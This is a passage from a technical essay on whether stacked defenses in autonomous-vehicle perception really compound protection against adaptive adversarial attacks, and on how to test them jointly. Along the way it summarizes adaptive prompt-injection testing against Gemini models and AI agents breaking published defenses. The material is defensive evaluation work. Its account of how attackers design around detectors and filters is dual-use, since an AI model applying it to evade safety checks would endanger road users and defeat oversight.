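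The 100% result is the best case for emergency braking. The simulation gave the brake correct distances, whereas real radars and cameras can miss things even without an attack. The other vehicles were mostly moving, so the test provides little evidence about braking for small stationary objects such as cones. Chen and colleagues add that some cars switch emergency braking off while driver assistance is active, so it can't stop an attack during that time.

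An emergency brake counts as a separate layer against a missed object only if it is active, reacts to that kind of object at that speed, and gets its data by a route the attack doesn't corrupt. A brake that uses only the main system's list of objects fails the last condition, as it would have in Cao and colleagues' simulated collisions with the altered cone. One that uses raw lidar points can meet it if its designers set it to treat a small cluster of points as an obstacle. Such cautious braking can also make phantom objects more harmful by causing sudden stops in traffic.

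A separate radar would protect against a pattern that affects only the camera. It is less certain to help against the objects that Zhu and colleagues used to hide a vehicle from camera, lidar and radar together. A manufacturer that wants to count a radar-based brake as a defense would therefore need to know the brake's vulnerability rate under attacks that also target the radar.

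## When does an additional layer add real protection?

Most of the defenses described so far became much less effective once an attacker designed around them. An extra layer can still help against an adaptive attacker in four situations: when defeating it makes another layer harder to defeat, when there is a proven limit on what any attack within the budget can do, when it forces the attacker to spend extra resources on every attack, or when it depends on a random choice or a secret. Researchers have tried all four, though not always against an attacker who knew about the defense.

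### Conflicting demands

Weak layers can make a strong stack if the attacks that defeat them are incompatible, because this lowers the factor k in the formula for the joint success rate. One way to make attacks incompatible is to have two networks describe the same picture and compare their answers. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) paired a network that draws boxes around objects with one that marks each object's exact pixels. A box and a marked shape match if they overlap enough and have the same label. The consistency score combines the share of boxes that have a match with the share of shapes that do, and a low score raises an alarm.

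The attacker in the main test knew one network completely and ignored the other. The measure of detection was the *AUC*, the probability that a random attacked image gets a lower score than a random ordinary one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Most of the 30 pairs of networks exceeded 0.95, and the best reached 0.999. Oddly, the best pairs had similar architectures. Attacks transferred between the two networks but caused different damage in each, such as different numbers of phantom objects, and this mismatch revealed the attack.

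Chen, Monteuuis and Petit then attacked both networks together, first ignoring the check and then adding a reward for making the two outputs agree. Accuracy in the table is mean average precision, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Attack | Accuracy, boxes | Accuracy, shapes | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.8 | 19.8 | 0.91 |
| Box network only | 0.04 | 7.1 | 0.10 |
| Both networks | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
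| Both, with a reward for agreement | 1.2 | 2.7 | 0.52 |

The attacker had to accept slightly less damage to make the networks agree somewhat more, and the check's AUC was still 0.95. This is evidence that the two demands conflict, but an AUC of 0.95 is weaker than it sounds. If the scores of ordinary and attacked images follow normal curves of equal width, a threshold that gives 1% false alarms catches about 98% of attacks at an AUC of 0.999 but only 50% at 0.95. The adaptive test used a less similar pair of networks than the one that scored 0.999, so adaptation may not explain the whole drop. The attack could also be improved, because it rewarded similarity between the networks' preliminary proposals rather than targeting the score that the check computes. The researchers acknowledge that a better objective may exist.

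A bigger problem for vehicles is that these attacks disrupted the whole image, whereas hiding one cone requires much less disruption. Suppose both networks normally report the same ten objects. If the attacker removes the cone from both outputs, nine boxes match nine shapes and the score is a perfect 1. If only the box network misses the cone, the two shares are 9/9 and 9/10, and the score is about 0.95, which is higher than the 0.91 of an average ordinary image. Comparing the outputs object by object would catch a cone missing from one of them, but no comparison of these two networks can catch a cone missing from both.

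In a road test, a printed stop sign fooled the box network at 25 and 20 meters, but the other network still recognized the sign and the check logged an alarm. The researchers had designed the sign against the box network alone, so this static test did not measure how the pair would perform against an attack designed for both networks.

### A guarantee against every patch

A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change its answer for a given image. The proof holds even if the attacker knows everything about the defense, so a better search for attacks can't overturn it. *PatchCleanser* (2021), by Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, introduced a design that several later defenses build on. It protects an image classifier against an adversarial patch, which is an area, such as a sticker, where the attacker can choose every pixel.

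PatchCleanser covers the sticker without knowing where it is. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) applies it to 32 × 32 pixel pictures of signs with 5 × 5 pixel stickers. The defense uses 36 masks of 9 × 9 pixels in a 6 × 6 grid, with a new mask starting every 5 pixels. A sticker that starts in column 12 fills columns 12 to 16, and the masks that start in column 10 cover columns 10 to 18. The same holds for rows, so one of the masks always covers the sticker completely. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to images with several labels, notes that there is no guarantee without full coverage.

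Suppose a sticker makes the classifier read a speed limit of 100 as 120. The defense works as follows:

1. It classifies the picture 36 times, with a different mask each time. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer. Here, 35 answers are 120, and the one with the sticker covered is 100.
2. It takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds a second mask, in all 36 positions. If every result matches the dissenting answer, it returns that answer. The sticker is already covered, so all 36 results are 100, and the defense returns 100.
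3. If no dissenting answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

An attacker might try to create a false dissenting prediction by making the classifier output 80 under one particular mask. But one of the 36 second masks covers the sticker, and with that mask added the classifier outputs 100, so 80 fails the test.

This requires the classifier to read the clean sign correctly under every pair of masks. There are 36 × 37 / 2 = 666 combinations, counting each mask paired with itself. If the classifier gets all 666 right, no sticker of that size, whatever its content or position, can change the defense's answer. The share of test images that pass is the *certified accuracy*, and the layer's vulnerability rate q can't exceed 1 minus that share. Since the joint success rate J never exceeds the smallest q, a certified layer limits J for the whole stack, however dependent the other layers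 are.

### How much masking can certify

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories, PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of ordinary images correctly and certifies 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports certifying 75.5% with a single round of masks that covers every patch position six times. The 75.5% figure needs some caution, because the paper's theorems prove that the masks cover the patch, but the answer also depends on a vote. When the predictions disagree, the defense looks for a label that appears exactly six times. An attacker can influence every prediction in which the patch is still visible, and might be able to make a wrong label appear six times.

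Traffic signs are harder because the part that matters is small and central. With an ordinarily trained network, Saxena and colleagues could certify only 4.8% of signs, although the network read 99.2% of uncovered signs correctly. In a smaller network, the error rate was about 3% with a mask near the edge and 50% to 59% with one over the center, because speed limit signs for 30, 50 and 80 look alike once the digits are covered. None of 651 speed limit signs could be certified. Training the larger network on masked signs raised its certified accuracy to 60.0%.

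The same defended network read 85.7% of signs correctly under actual patch attacks, but those attacks targeted the network without its masks, so the 85.7% is a static result. The 60.0% is a proven minimum. Accuracy against the best possible attack lies between the two, which puts the vulnerability rate between 14.3% and 40%. That is far above 1 in 1,000, but most published defenses have no proven upper limit on their vulnerability rate.

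The guarantee covers only one square patch up to a set size. A slightly larger sticker may be too big for any mask to cover. To certify against two stickers with the same masks, the classifier would have to be right under every combination of four masks, which raises the number of combinations from 666 to 82,251. The guarantee doesn't cover the dented cone because the dent isn't a patch. It changes the cone's shape across the whole surface and alters the lidar reading too. Saxena and colleagues also tested only digital patches on images already cropped to the sign, so their figures don't account for finding the sign in the road scene.

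Certified accuracy is also measured on clean test images, and a car on the road can't tell whether its current image is clean. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that the usual masking check can never certify an image whose patch already fools the classifier, even when the defense recovers the right label. The paper's method, which uses up to four masks, reaches a certified accuracy of 35.1% on such images from ImageNet with a patch 16 pixels wide. It still assumes that each image has at most one patch. A car could use such a certificate to decide when to trust a reading, but most of the time it wouldn't have one.

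### Costs the attacker pays every time

An attacker who makes N attacks with one design spends, per attack,

F/N + v

where F is the one-time cost of developing the design and v is the cost of carrying it out each time. Suppose development costs $50,000 and each printed cone costs $100. A single attack costs $50,100, but with 1,000 attacks the cost falls to $150 each. A layer that doubles the development cost raises this to only $200. One that adds $1,000 of unavoidable work at the roadside raises it to $1,150.

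Most of the layers in the earlier experiments raised only F, because they made the search longer or required more computing. Equipment also belongs partly in F if the attacker can reuse it. The effort that recurs with each attack is that of being present, gaining access to a particular car and coordinating actions at the right moment. The simulated phantom pedestrian attack required this kind of recurring effort because it needed a line of sight and synchronized signals.

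A layer that only makes an attack harder protects the vehicle until someone finds an easier method. The dented cone removed the need for synchronized lasers, and Zhu and colleagues' reflecting objects did the same for exactly timed radar signals.

In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) argue that evading their detector would take substantial resources, but they tested it only against attackers unaware of it. The detector checks for inconsistencies among three overlapping camera views and between successive frames. They trained it to recognize three attacks: sound waves that disturb a camera's stabilizer and blur the image, electromagnetic interference that adds colored strips, and digital changes that create phantom objects. These attacks did serious harm in simulation, where continuous blur cut one driving program's score from 100 to 0.13 even though its lidar was untouched. The detector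 classified all 4,450 test samples correctly, including 1,780 without an attack.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might adapt, but argue that evading the detector would take very precise sound or electromagnetic patterns, which background noise makes hard to produce. This is plausible, and the attacker would face this difficulty in every attack. But nobody has measured how great the difficulty is, and the argument doesn't extend to the digital attack, where the main obstacle is getting into the car's software and one software flaw can give access to a whole fleet. The perfect score is therefore a static pass rate for three known attacks and doesn't measure how the detector performs against an adaptive attacker.

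### Randomness and secrets

A defense can choose at random how to resize an image, which of several networks to run or where to point a camera. The attacker then can't know which version of the defense will face the attack, but can still prepare for all of them. Let r stand for the random choice and δ for the attack. The attacker looks for the δ with the highest average success,

s(δ) = P(δ succeeds for a random r)

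by simulating many values of r, averaging the gradients and taking a step in the average direction. Athalye and colleagues used this approach to break randomized image defenses. If one attack works for nearly every r, randomness adds almost nothing.

*Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a face recognition experiment in which the attacker wore patterned glasses to pass as someone else. The system combined views from randomly chosen camera positions. Three kinds of attack that had worked 99% to 100% of the time against a fixed view succeeded only 4% to 8% of the time against the combined views. A fourth, designed to work on average across many viewing angles, succeeded 77% of the time.

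A designer can still use the uncertainty in each try. If two layers make separate random choices, a fixed attack δ defeats both with probability s₁(δ) · s₂(δ). The random choices create this independence, so the designer doesn't have to argue for it. But the attacker still picks the δ that makes this product largest. If one attack defeats each layer 90% of the time, it defeats both 81% of the time.

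Making new random choices in every frame helps more against missed objects, because the attacker has to succeed in frame after frame. With s = 0.8, an attack gets through 6 frames in a row 26% of the time and through 60 frames about once in 650,000 tries. Trackers in the earlier studies were set to keep an object in memory for 5 to 60 frames, so those with a long memory would gain a lot from new random choices in each frame. These choices do little against phantom objects, where one success may be enough.

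Random processing can also harm normal driving. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested random resizing, padding and noise on the network OpenPilot uses to estimate the distance to the car ahead. Within 20 meters, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34 meters, and the defense cut this to 5 meters. At 60 to 80 meters, the same defense made the car ahead seem about 21 meters too close, while the attack alone had caused an error of 8 meters. The attacks were not adapted to the defense, so even the improvement at close range doesn't show that the defense would work against an adaptive attacker.

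Keeping a defense's design secret adds protection until an attacker learns the design. Secrecy probably helps explain why printed patterns from research papers mostly failed on commercial cars, and Athena was harder to fool when attackers could see only its output labels. But all cars of the same model share the design, so the defender can't easily replace it once an attacker has bought a car and studied it. A secret random key for each car would be better, because extracting one key wouldn't expose the rest of the fleet. The attacker could still optimize an attack for the average over all possible keys.

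### A camera that looks again

REIN-EAD, the defense Yang and colleagues propose, replaces random camera movement with a learned policy. One network interprets what the camera has recorded so far, and another chooses where it moves next to reduce the uncertainty. The patch has to keep fooling the system as the camera moves to the views where the patch works worst.

The researchers tested REIN-EAD and seven other defenses on classifying scanned objects with a patch on their surface. The table gives attack success rates for REIN-EAD and four of the others. The static column covers three attacks in which the attacker has full knowledge of the classifier.

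| Defense | Static attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| REIN-EAD | 3–4% | 29% |
| DIFFender (repairs the image with a generative model) | 21–61% | 45% |
| SAC (finds and removes the patch) | 10% | 57% |
| DOA (trains on patched images) | 7% | 60% |
| PatchZero (finds and blanks out the patch) | 5–8% | 81% |

PatchZero would rank second among these defenses on static results alone. REIN-EAD did best in both columns, but its failure rate rose about seven- to ninefold under adaptation, and the 29% comes from an approximate attack. That attack optimized the patch for the average over random movements instead of following the camera's actual decisions.

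In the face recognition task, Yang and colleagues also attacked the two networks separately. They tried to corrupt the system's running interpretation in one attack and to make the camera stay still in another. An attack on the whole pipeline has to trace gradients through every movement, and four movements took almost 90 GB of graphics memory. The researchers saved memory by repeating some calculations, which let them attack the full pipeline of the four-step predecessor, EAD, but not that of REIN-EAD, which takes 16 steps.

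When the attacker tried to avoid being recognized, the full attack on EAD succeeded 16% of the time and the approximate one 22%. The full attack uses exact gradients and should do at least as well as the approximation, so its search probably got stuck. Yang and colleagues suggest that unstable gradients are the reason. Against REIN-EAD, the approximate attack succeeded 8% of the time, and there is no figure for the full attack. A shortage of memory is also weak protection, because an attacker with more hardware can run the attack once and reuse the resulting patch.

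In a static test in the CARLA simulator, patches on the sides of 41 vehicle models cut an ordinary detector's average precision from 81% to between 28% and 39%, while REIN-EAD stayed at 82% to 83%. A car in traffic can't circle an obstacle to get a better look, so it's uncertain how much of this benefit would carry over. A car with several cameras might get part of the benefit by comparing its existing views.

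Only one of the three runtime checks for vehicles, the consistency check, was tested against an adaptive attack on road scenes. REIN-EAD was tested against one on faces and scanned objects, and AD² was not tested against any.

### The price of more alarms

Every detector sometimes raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. If three detectors each do so in 1% of ordinary scenes, independently of each other, the share of scenes with at least one false alarm is

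1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97%

Suppose a car has three detectors, each with a 1% false alarm rate, and any one of them can raise the alarm. The combined false alarm rate is 2.97% if their errors are independent and 1% if their false alarms always coincide. Diverse detectors are better at covering each other's misses, but their false alarms also overlap less, which raises the combined rate. At 100 scenes an hour, a 2.97% rate means about three false alarms an hour. If one scene in a million contains an attack, the car will have almost 30,000 false alarms for every attack, so no manufacturer could let it brake hard at each alarm.

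A designer can hold the total false alarm rate at 1% by making each of three detectors less sensitive, with a rate of about 0.33% each. Suppose each detector has an AUC of 0.95 and the same normal curves as before. One detector alone catches 50% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, but only 35% at 0.33%. If their misses are independent, the three together catch 73%. But if a joint attack that gets past one always gets past the others, the three together still catch only 35%, less than the 50% that one detector would catch alone. Adding detectors under a fixed limit on false alarms can therefore reduce protection against adaptive attackers.

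A low false-alarm rate per sample can still mean frequent false alarms during driving. AD² raised no false alarms on 1,780 ordinary samples, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.17% per sample. At 20 frames a second, that could mean a false alarm every 30 seconds. Waiting for several alarms in a row would remove many of them but delay the response to a real attack.

Other kinds of layers have similar drawbacks. Sahu and colleagues tested several driving programs, including Interfuser, which has a safety controller that restricts its actions. They say the controller made attacks less harmful, but it also made the car stop unnecessarily, and even without an attack the program ran out of time after 74% of the route. The certified sign reader misread 6.3% of ordinary signs, about eight times as many as the undefended network. In the tests of Chen, Wang and colleagues, repairing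 an attacked image with a generative model took one to two seconds, during which a car at 30 mph travels 13 to 27 meters.

### Is a costlier attack good enough?

A carmaker may reply that it doesn't have to make attacks impossible. Anyone who wants to cause a crash can already leave a block of concrete in a dark lane, and few people do. Once fooling the perception system takes more effort than leaving the concrete, further protection may not be worth the money. This argument has considerable merit. Combining filters more than tripled the distortion needed to fool a digit classifier, and redesigning a stop-sign attack to get past the tracker required a model of the whole car. Obstacles like these would deter many would-be attackers.

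But an altered cone has advantages over a concrete block. It looks ordinary, harmful intent is hard to show, and the same file can produce copies for thousands of roads. The cone should be compared with the few other attacks that share these advantages.

The vulnerability rate also depends on the attack budget B, so we can write it as q(B). A layer that only makes attacks more expensive shifts this curve to the right without lowering the level it eventually reaches. It protects against attackers whose budgets fall between the old cost and the new one, so its value depends on how many such attackers there are. Nobody has good data on that, and the answer changes as tools improve. AI agents have already cut the cost of an attempt on some published defenses to a few dollars.

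Making attacks take more effort is still a sound reason to install a layer if its false alarms are tolerable, and the added effort can justify a lower feasibility rating under ISO/SAE 21434. It doesn't provide a probability that can be multiplied in a safety argument, because tripling the effort an attack takes doesn't make it succeed in a third as many scenes.

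## What test would justify multiplying per-layer failure probabilities?

To justify multiplying the probabilities, a tester would have to show that an attacker who can defeat one layer in a scene is no more likely than usual to defeat the next layer in that scene. Separate tests of each layer can't show this, however strong the attacks are. The tester has to attack the layers one at a time and then together, using the same scenes and attack budget.

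Published guidance covers part of this test. Athalye et al. and Tramèr et al. each broke a series of defenses and drew up rules for testing them. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) gives a long checklist. All three deal mainly with a single defended classifier. The steps that concern dependence between layers are inferences from the formulas for the joint success rate J and the dependence ratio c.

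| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Fix the harmful event, the scenes and the attack budget | Budget: Carlini and colleagues. Event and scenes: inference |
| 2. Freeze the stack | Athalye and colleagues |
| 3. Attack each layer adaptively | All three guides |
| 4. Attack all layers jointly, with a new search for each added layer | Joint attack: Carlini and colleagues, Tramèr and colleagues. New searches: inference |
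| 5. Check that the attacks are strong | All three guides |
| 6. Confirm the results in closed loop | Inference from the stop-sign study by Wang and colleagues |
| 7. Use separate attack teams | Inference |
| 8. Set a stopping rule | Inference |
| 9. Set an expiry date | Inference from the rule of Athalye and colleagues for modified defenses |

### Fixing the claim before the attack

The test starts by defining the harmful event, because a layer's failure matters only if it leads to that event. For the dented cone, the event could be a collision at more than 10 km/h, so a slower crash would not count. In the stop-sign study, the event was the car crossing the stop line.

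The scenes should be a random sample of the roads, speeds and weather in which the car will drive, and the developers should not have seen them. Scenes in which the car hits an ordinary cone don't belong in the sample, because a crash there would count as a successful attack even though the car crashes without one.

The budget has to specify the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Carlini and colleagues point out that a claim of robustness is otherwise either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A testable claim for the cone might be that an attacker who knows the whole stack, and may move each point of the surface by up to 2 cm, can cause the collision in at most 1 in 1,000 such scenes. The attackers in the test must then keep to the same limit.

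Computing time should not be part of the budget. Athalye and colleagues write that a defense that takes ten seconds to break is no more robust than one that takes one second. The designers of one randomized defense had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible and reported 32.8% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues carried out such an attack and reduced the accuracy to zero.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defender to keep information secret if it is easy to replace after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. A random key for each car could meet both conditions, but the design of the camera network meets neither.

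The developers then freeze the stack, including every alarm threshold. Athalye and colleagues call an attack adaptive only if the attacker builds it after the defense is completely specified. They compare the final attack to machine learning test data, which developers must not use for tuning. The frozen specification should include the false alarm rate in ordinary driving, because a car that stops for everything would pass any test for missed objects.

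### Attacking the layers, then the stack

The attackers first target each layer with an attack designed to defeat it while the rest of the stack is running, which gives the vulnerability rates q. They then search for one object that defeats every layer, which gives J. Tramèr and colleagues advise attacking the whole defense where possible, but also looking for the one or two components whose failure would be enough to defeat it.

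A joint search in every scene can be expensive, so the tester may prefer to add layers one at a time. Suppose the attackers can defeat layer A in a share q_A of scenes. They go back to those scenes and search again, this time for an object that defeats both A and B. If they succeed in a share r_B of them, then

J = q_A · r_B

With a third layer, J = q_A · r_B · r_C, where r_C is the share of the remaining scenes in which a further search defeats all three layers. This multiplication is valid even if the layers are dependent, because the tester measures each later rate only in scenes where the attackers have already beaten the earlier layers.

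Each time a layer is added, the tester has to search again for attacks that defeat the whole stack. Suppose layer A is vulnerable in 200 of 1,000 scenes, and the tester replays those 200 successful attacks against layer B. If 30 of them also get past B, the tester reports a joint rate of 3%. But those attacks were designed against A alone, so the 30 successes measure only how often they transfer to B. Attackers who design for both layers might defeat both in 150 of the 200 scenes.

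### Is the attack strong enough?

An attack can fail because the stack is strong or because the search is poor. Most published checks for a poor search look for results that a competent one could not produce.

| Check | Sign of a weak attack |
|---|---|
| Double the number of search steps | The attack succeeds in more scenes |
| Allow larger changes | The success rate falls |
| Remove all limits on the changes | The attack still fails in some scenes |
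| Try random changes, searches without gradients, and attacks built on similar networks | They succeed in scenes where the gradient search failed |
| Switch off the random choices in a defense | The attack still fails |

Removing the limits would let an attacker shrink the cone to nothing, so a search that still fails must contain an error. Comparing results with those of weaker attackers is just as useful. The designers of a defense called thermometer encoding reported 80% accuracy against attackers with full knowledge, but only 67% against attacks transferred from another network. Extra knowledge can't make an attacker worse off, so the 80% figure must have been too high. Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to 30%.

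Adaptive attacks can also do worse than static ones. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested defenses for Google's Gemini language models against malicious instructions hidden in emails and other retrieved data. In 8 of 24 combinations of attack and defense, the adaptive version succeeded less often than the static one. They suspect that the defended model gave the attack's search poor feedback while remaining vulnerable. The tester should therefore count a scene as vulnerable if any attack within the budget, static or adaptive, worked there.

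A more direct check is to plant a weakness and see whether the attack finds it. In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) alter a network slightly so that every image is certain to have an adversarial example within the permitted changes. A sound attack must then succeed on every image. For 11 of 13 published defenses, the original evaluation failed this test, while the stronger attacks that later broke those defenses passed it. The attack that found only 60% of the planted examples in "Ensemble everything everywhere" failed in the same way.

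For a stack, the planted weakness should let the same object defeat every layer. Otherwise, the check covers only the searches against individual layers, not the joint search for an object that defeats them all. If the joint search finds only 60% of the planted weaknesses, the tester should improve the search rather than divide its result by 0.6 to correct for the misses, since natural weaknesses may be harder to find than planted ones.

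A stack also allows a check that a single classifier doesn't. Every scene in J must also count toward q_A. If the joint search succeeds in scenes where the search against A alone failed, the search against A was too weak.

Passing all these checks doesn't prove that an attack is strong. Carlini and colleagues call their checklist neither necessary nor sufficient, and they warn against following it mechanically.

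### From a missed object to a crash

The attackers next test their objects in closed loop, with the tracker, planner and brakes running. If the car stops in time, they search again, this time accounting for braking distance and the tracker's memory. Without this second round, the tester in the stop-sign study would have concluded that the later layers stopped every attack, but redesigned attacks got past them in 72% of runs.

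The number of runs also matters. Wang and colleagues made ten runs for each combination of detector and speed. If none of ten runs has a violation, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 26%, at 95% confidence.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that validating a simulator is as hard as validating the car. A simulator may predict the accident rate correctly for one version of the driving software and still be wrong about the next, if the new version sometimes makes an odd maneuver that confuses human drivers in ways the simulator doesn't model. Searching for attacks in a simulator adds a similar problem, because the search will exploit any error in how the simulator renders a dent. Filming real objects and feeding the measured detection rates into the simulation, as in the stop-sign study, removes some of these errors. The tester could also build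 a random sample of the simulated objects, including both successes and failures, and try them on a real car.

### Who attacks, and when they stop

A stack's designers are badly placed to break it. Carlini and colleagues ask designers to change their frame of mind completely and try as hard as possible to show that their defense is ineffective. But nearly all of the thirteen defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke came from designers who had tried adaptive attacks. An outside team paid for the weaknesses it finds has better incentives, but it needs a working copy of the stack. According to Carlini and colleagues, the group that attacked the 2018 defenses spent five times as long re-implementing them as testing them.

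Comparing the results of two teams working separately gives a rough estimate of how many vulnerable scenes both missed. Suppose the first team defeats the whole stack in 130 scenes and the second in 120, with 100 scenes in common, so that together they have found 150. The second team found 100 of the first team's 130 scenes, or 77%. If it found the same share of all vulnerable scenes, there are about 156 in total, and both teams missed about six. This estimate is probably too low, because a scene that is hard for one team to attack is likely to be hard for the other. The same kind of dependence between layers makes it wrong to multiply their failure probabilities.

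The number of scenes must be fixed in advance. A stack with a true joint failure rate of 1 in 1,000 gets through 3,000 scenes without a failure about 5% of the time. If the manufacturer may retest on new scenes whenever the stack fails, up to 20 tests in total, the chance of at least one clean result is 64%. A stack repaired after a failure is a new stack, so its count starts from zero.

Any later change to the stack should also invalidate the result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that changing one line of planning code can introduce a failure that earlier driving could not have revealed. Old attacks are a poor check on a new version. When Shi and colleagues ran attacks designed for Gemini 2.0 on the newer Gemini 2.5, the success rate fell from 92% to 18%, but a new adaptive attack on Gemini 2.5 succeeded in 94.6% of cases in one scenario. Google DeepMind therefore runs its adaptive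 attacks continuously against past, current and future versions.

Test results should also expire when the stack hasn't changed, because attackers improve. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues stressed that adaptive attacks can't be automated. AI agents have since broken some of the real defenses in *AutoAdvExBench* without help. A limit of a few months would be reasonable at the current rate of progress, though any exact figure is a matter of judgment.

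### A worked example

Suppose the attackers have tested 1,000 scenes. Layer A is vulnerable in 200, layer B in 300, and both in 150. A joint attack defeats both layers in all 150 of those scenes.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability rate of A | 200 / 1,000 | 20% |
| Vulnerability rate of B | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| Joint rate predicted by the product | 0.20 × 0.30 | 6% |
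| Measured joint rate | 150 / 1,000 | 15% |
| Dependence ratio c | 0.15 / 0.06 | 2.5 |

Layer B resists attack in 70% of all scenes, but in only 25% of the scenes where A is vulnerable, which are the scenes where the car needs B. The ratio c could not have been much worse, because J can't exceed A's rate of 20%, which limits c to 3.3.

If both layers had been vulnerable in 180 scenes, but 30 of those scenes had no single attack that could defeat both, c would be 3.0 and the compatibility factor k would be 150/180, or 0.83. The correction to the product would still be k · c = 2.5.

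With 1,000 randomly chosen scenes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 13% to 17% for the joint rate and from about 2.3 to 2.7 for c, which rules out independence. But these intervals account only for sampling error in the choice of scenes. They assume that the attackers found every weakness in the scenes they tested.

Missed attacks can make c too high or too low. If the searches against A and B alone miss some weaknesses, their measured failure rates will be too low and c will be too high. A poor joint search makes c too low. For example, if the joint search succeeded in only 60 of the 150 scenes, the joint failure rate would be 6% and c would be exactly 1, which would wrongly suggest that the layers fail independently.

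The tester may claim that an attacker with this budget can defeat both layers in at least 13% of such scenes, but not that 17% is the maximum, because a better attack might succeed in more. A certificate, meaning a proof that a layer resists every attack within the budget, could supply an upper limit. Suppose layer A is certified in 600 of the 1,000 scenes. The attackers defeated A in 200 of the other 400, and the remaining 200 are undecided. J can't exceed A's vulnerability rate, so it is at most 40% in this sample, or about 43% after allowing for the choice of scenes. The true joint rate is therefore between 13% and 43%.

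### Thirty thousand scenes without a success

A manufacturer would hope for no successful attacks at all. If the true joint rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent scenes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Showing that the joint rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 scenes, each tested with a full joint attack, and no successful attacks. At ten minutes per search, that is 5,000 hours of computing, which 100 machines could finish in about two days. Running the same test on a track, with a newly made object for each scene, would be infeasible.

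If both layers have vulnerability rates of at most 1%, multiplying those rates gives the same limit of 1 in 10,000. To be 95% confident of both per-layer limits at once, the tester needs 97.5% confidence in each, a correction that *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* includes in its calculations. That takes about 370 scenes per layer without a successful attack, or 740 in total, about a fortieth of the direct test. But those scenes would contain no evidence about c, because neither layer failed in any of them. Proving independence at such low rates takes about as much data as the direct test, as it did for ordinary failures. After 30,000 joint attacks without a success, the manufacturer has its limit on J and no longer needs to multiply the per-layer rates.

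The scenes also have to be independent. Successive camera frames are nearly identical, so *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* counts only one frame for every 1 to 10 meters driven. Even that spacing is too short for attacks, because a cone that works at one point on a street will often work a few meters further on. Thirty thousand frames from 50 streets may amount to little more than 50 independent trials.

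### Failed attacks and certificates

Even 30,000 failures limit only the success rate of the attack that the teams used. Cao and colleagues got past both sensors with random dents in 8% of scenes. If that were 8 of 100 scenes, the upper limit on the success rate would be about 14% at 95% confidence. That limit would be correct for random dents, but the gradient-based cone succeeded in every scene, and testing more random dents would not have revealed this.

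A certificate avoids this problem because it covers every attack in a defined class. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) proves such a guarantee for several sensors that measure the same quantity, provided that an attacker corrupts fewer than half of them. Suppose five sensors measure the distance to the car ahead and an attacker controls two. The three uncorrupted sensors agree to within their normal error, so the software can always find three readings that agree. Any three readings include at least one from an uncorrupted sensor, so a value on which three agree can't be far from the truth. The proof holds for any method of corrupting the two sensors, but it doesn't cover an object that misleads three of the five. The dented cone might do that, because it affects every sensor that records its shape.

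Carlini and colleagues observe that a certificate usually covers particular test images and proves nothing about others. The tester therefore still has to sample scenes. If the proof succeeds in all of 3,000 random scenes, the 3/n rule implies that at most about 1 scene in 1,000 lacks it. This bound holds against any attacker within the budget, unlike the same bound derived from failed attacks.

If two layers have certificates, the tester doesn't need to multiply their failure probabilities for the tested scenes. The tester can count the scenes where neither layer has a certificate, whatever the dependence between the layers. Suppose layer A has a certificate in 600 of 1,000 scenes, layer B in 700, and at least one of them in 850. The attacker can defeat both in at most the other 150.

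### What argument remains for multiplying?

Multiplication would still be useful for failure rates too low to test directly, but it then requires a reason to assume independence other than the test results. The best reason is a mechanism the designer controls, such as separate random choices in each layer, although the tester still has to find the attack that does best against both layers. Using different sensors is a weaker reason, since one shape can affect them all.

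Tests can support such an argument by failing to refute it. The tester weakens both layers or increases the attack budget until failures are common enough to count, then measures c. A value well above 1 refutes independence. A value near 1 is encouraging but may not hold for the stronger layers, because the largest possible c grows as the failure rates fall. If both layers in the worked example improve until each is vulnerable in only 1% of scenes, the measured c of 2.5 would predict a joint rate of 1 in 4,000, but the true rate could be as high as 1 in 100.

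A joint rate below the product also needs an explanation. In one scenario that Shi and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 let through 94.6% of attacks without an added warning not to reveal private information. The older Gemini 2.0 let through 10.8% with the warning. The product of these rates is about 10%, but Gemini 2.5 with the warning let through only 6.2%. Beating one defense may make it harder to beat the other. The search for attacks may also have been less effective against the combination, or the warning may work better in the newer model. The three percentages don't show which explanation is right, so a safety argument shouldn't rely on the difference.

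### Attempts, hours and fleets

J is a rate per attempted scene because an attack happens when someone decides to carry it out, whereas a failure rate per hour suits events that happen by chance. Converting J to a rate per hour requires knowing how many attacks are attempted per hour of driving, which is not a property of the car.

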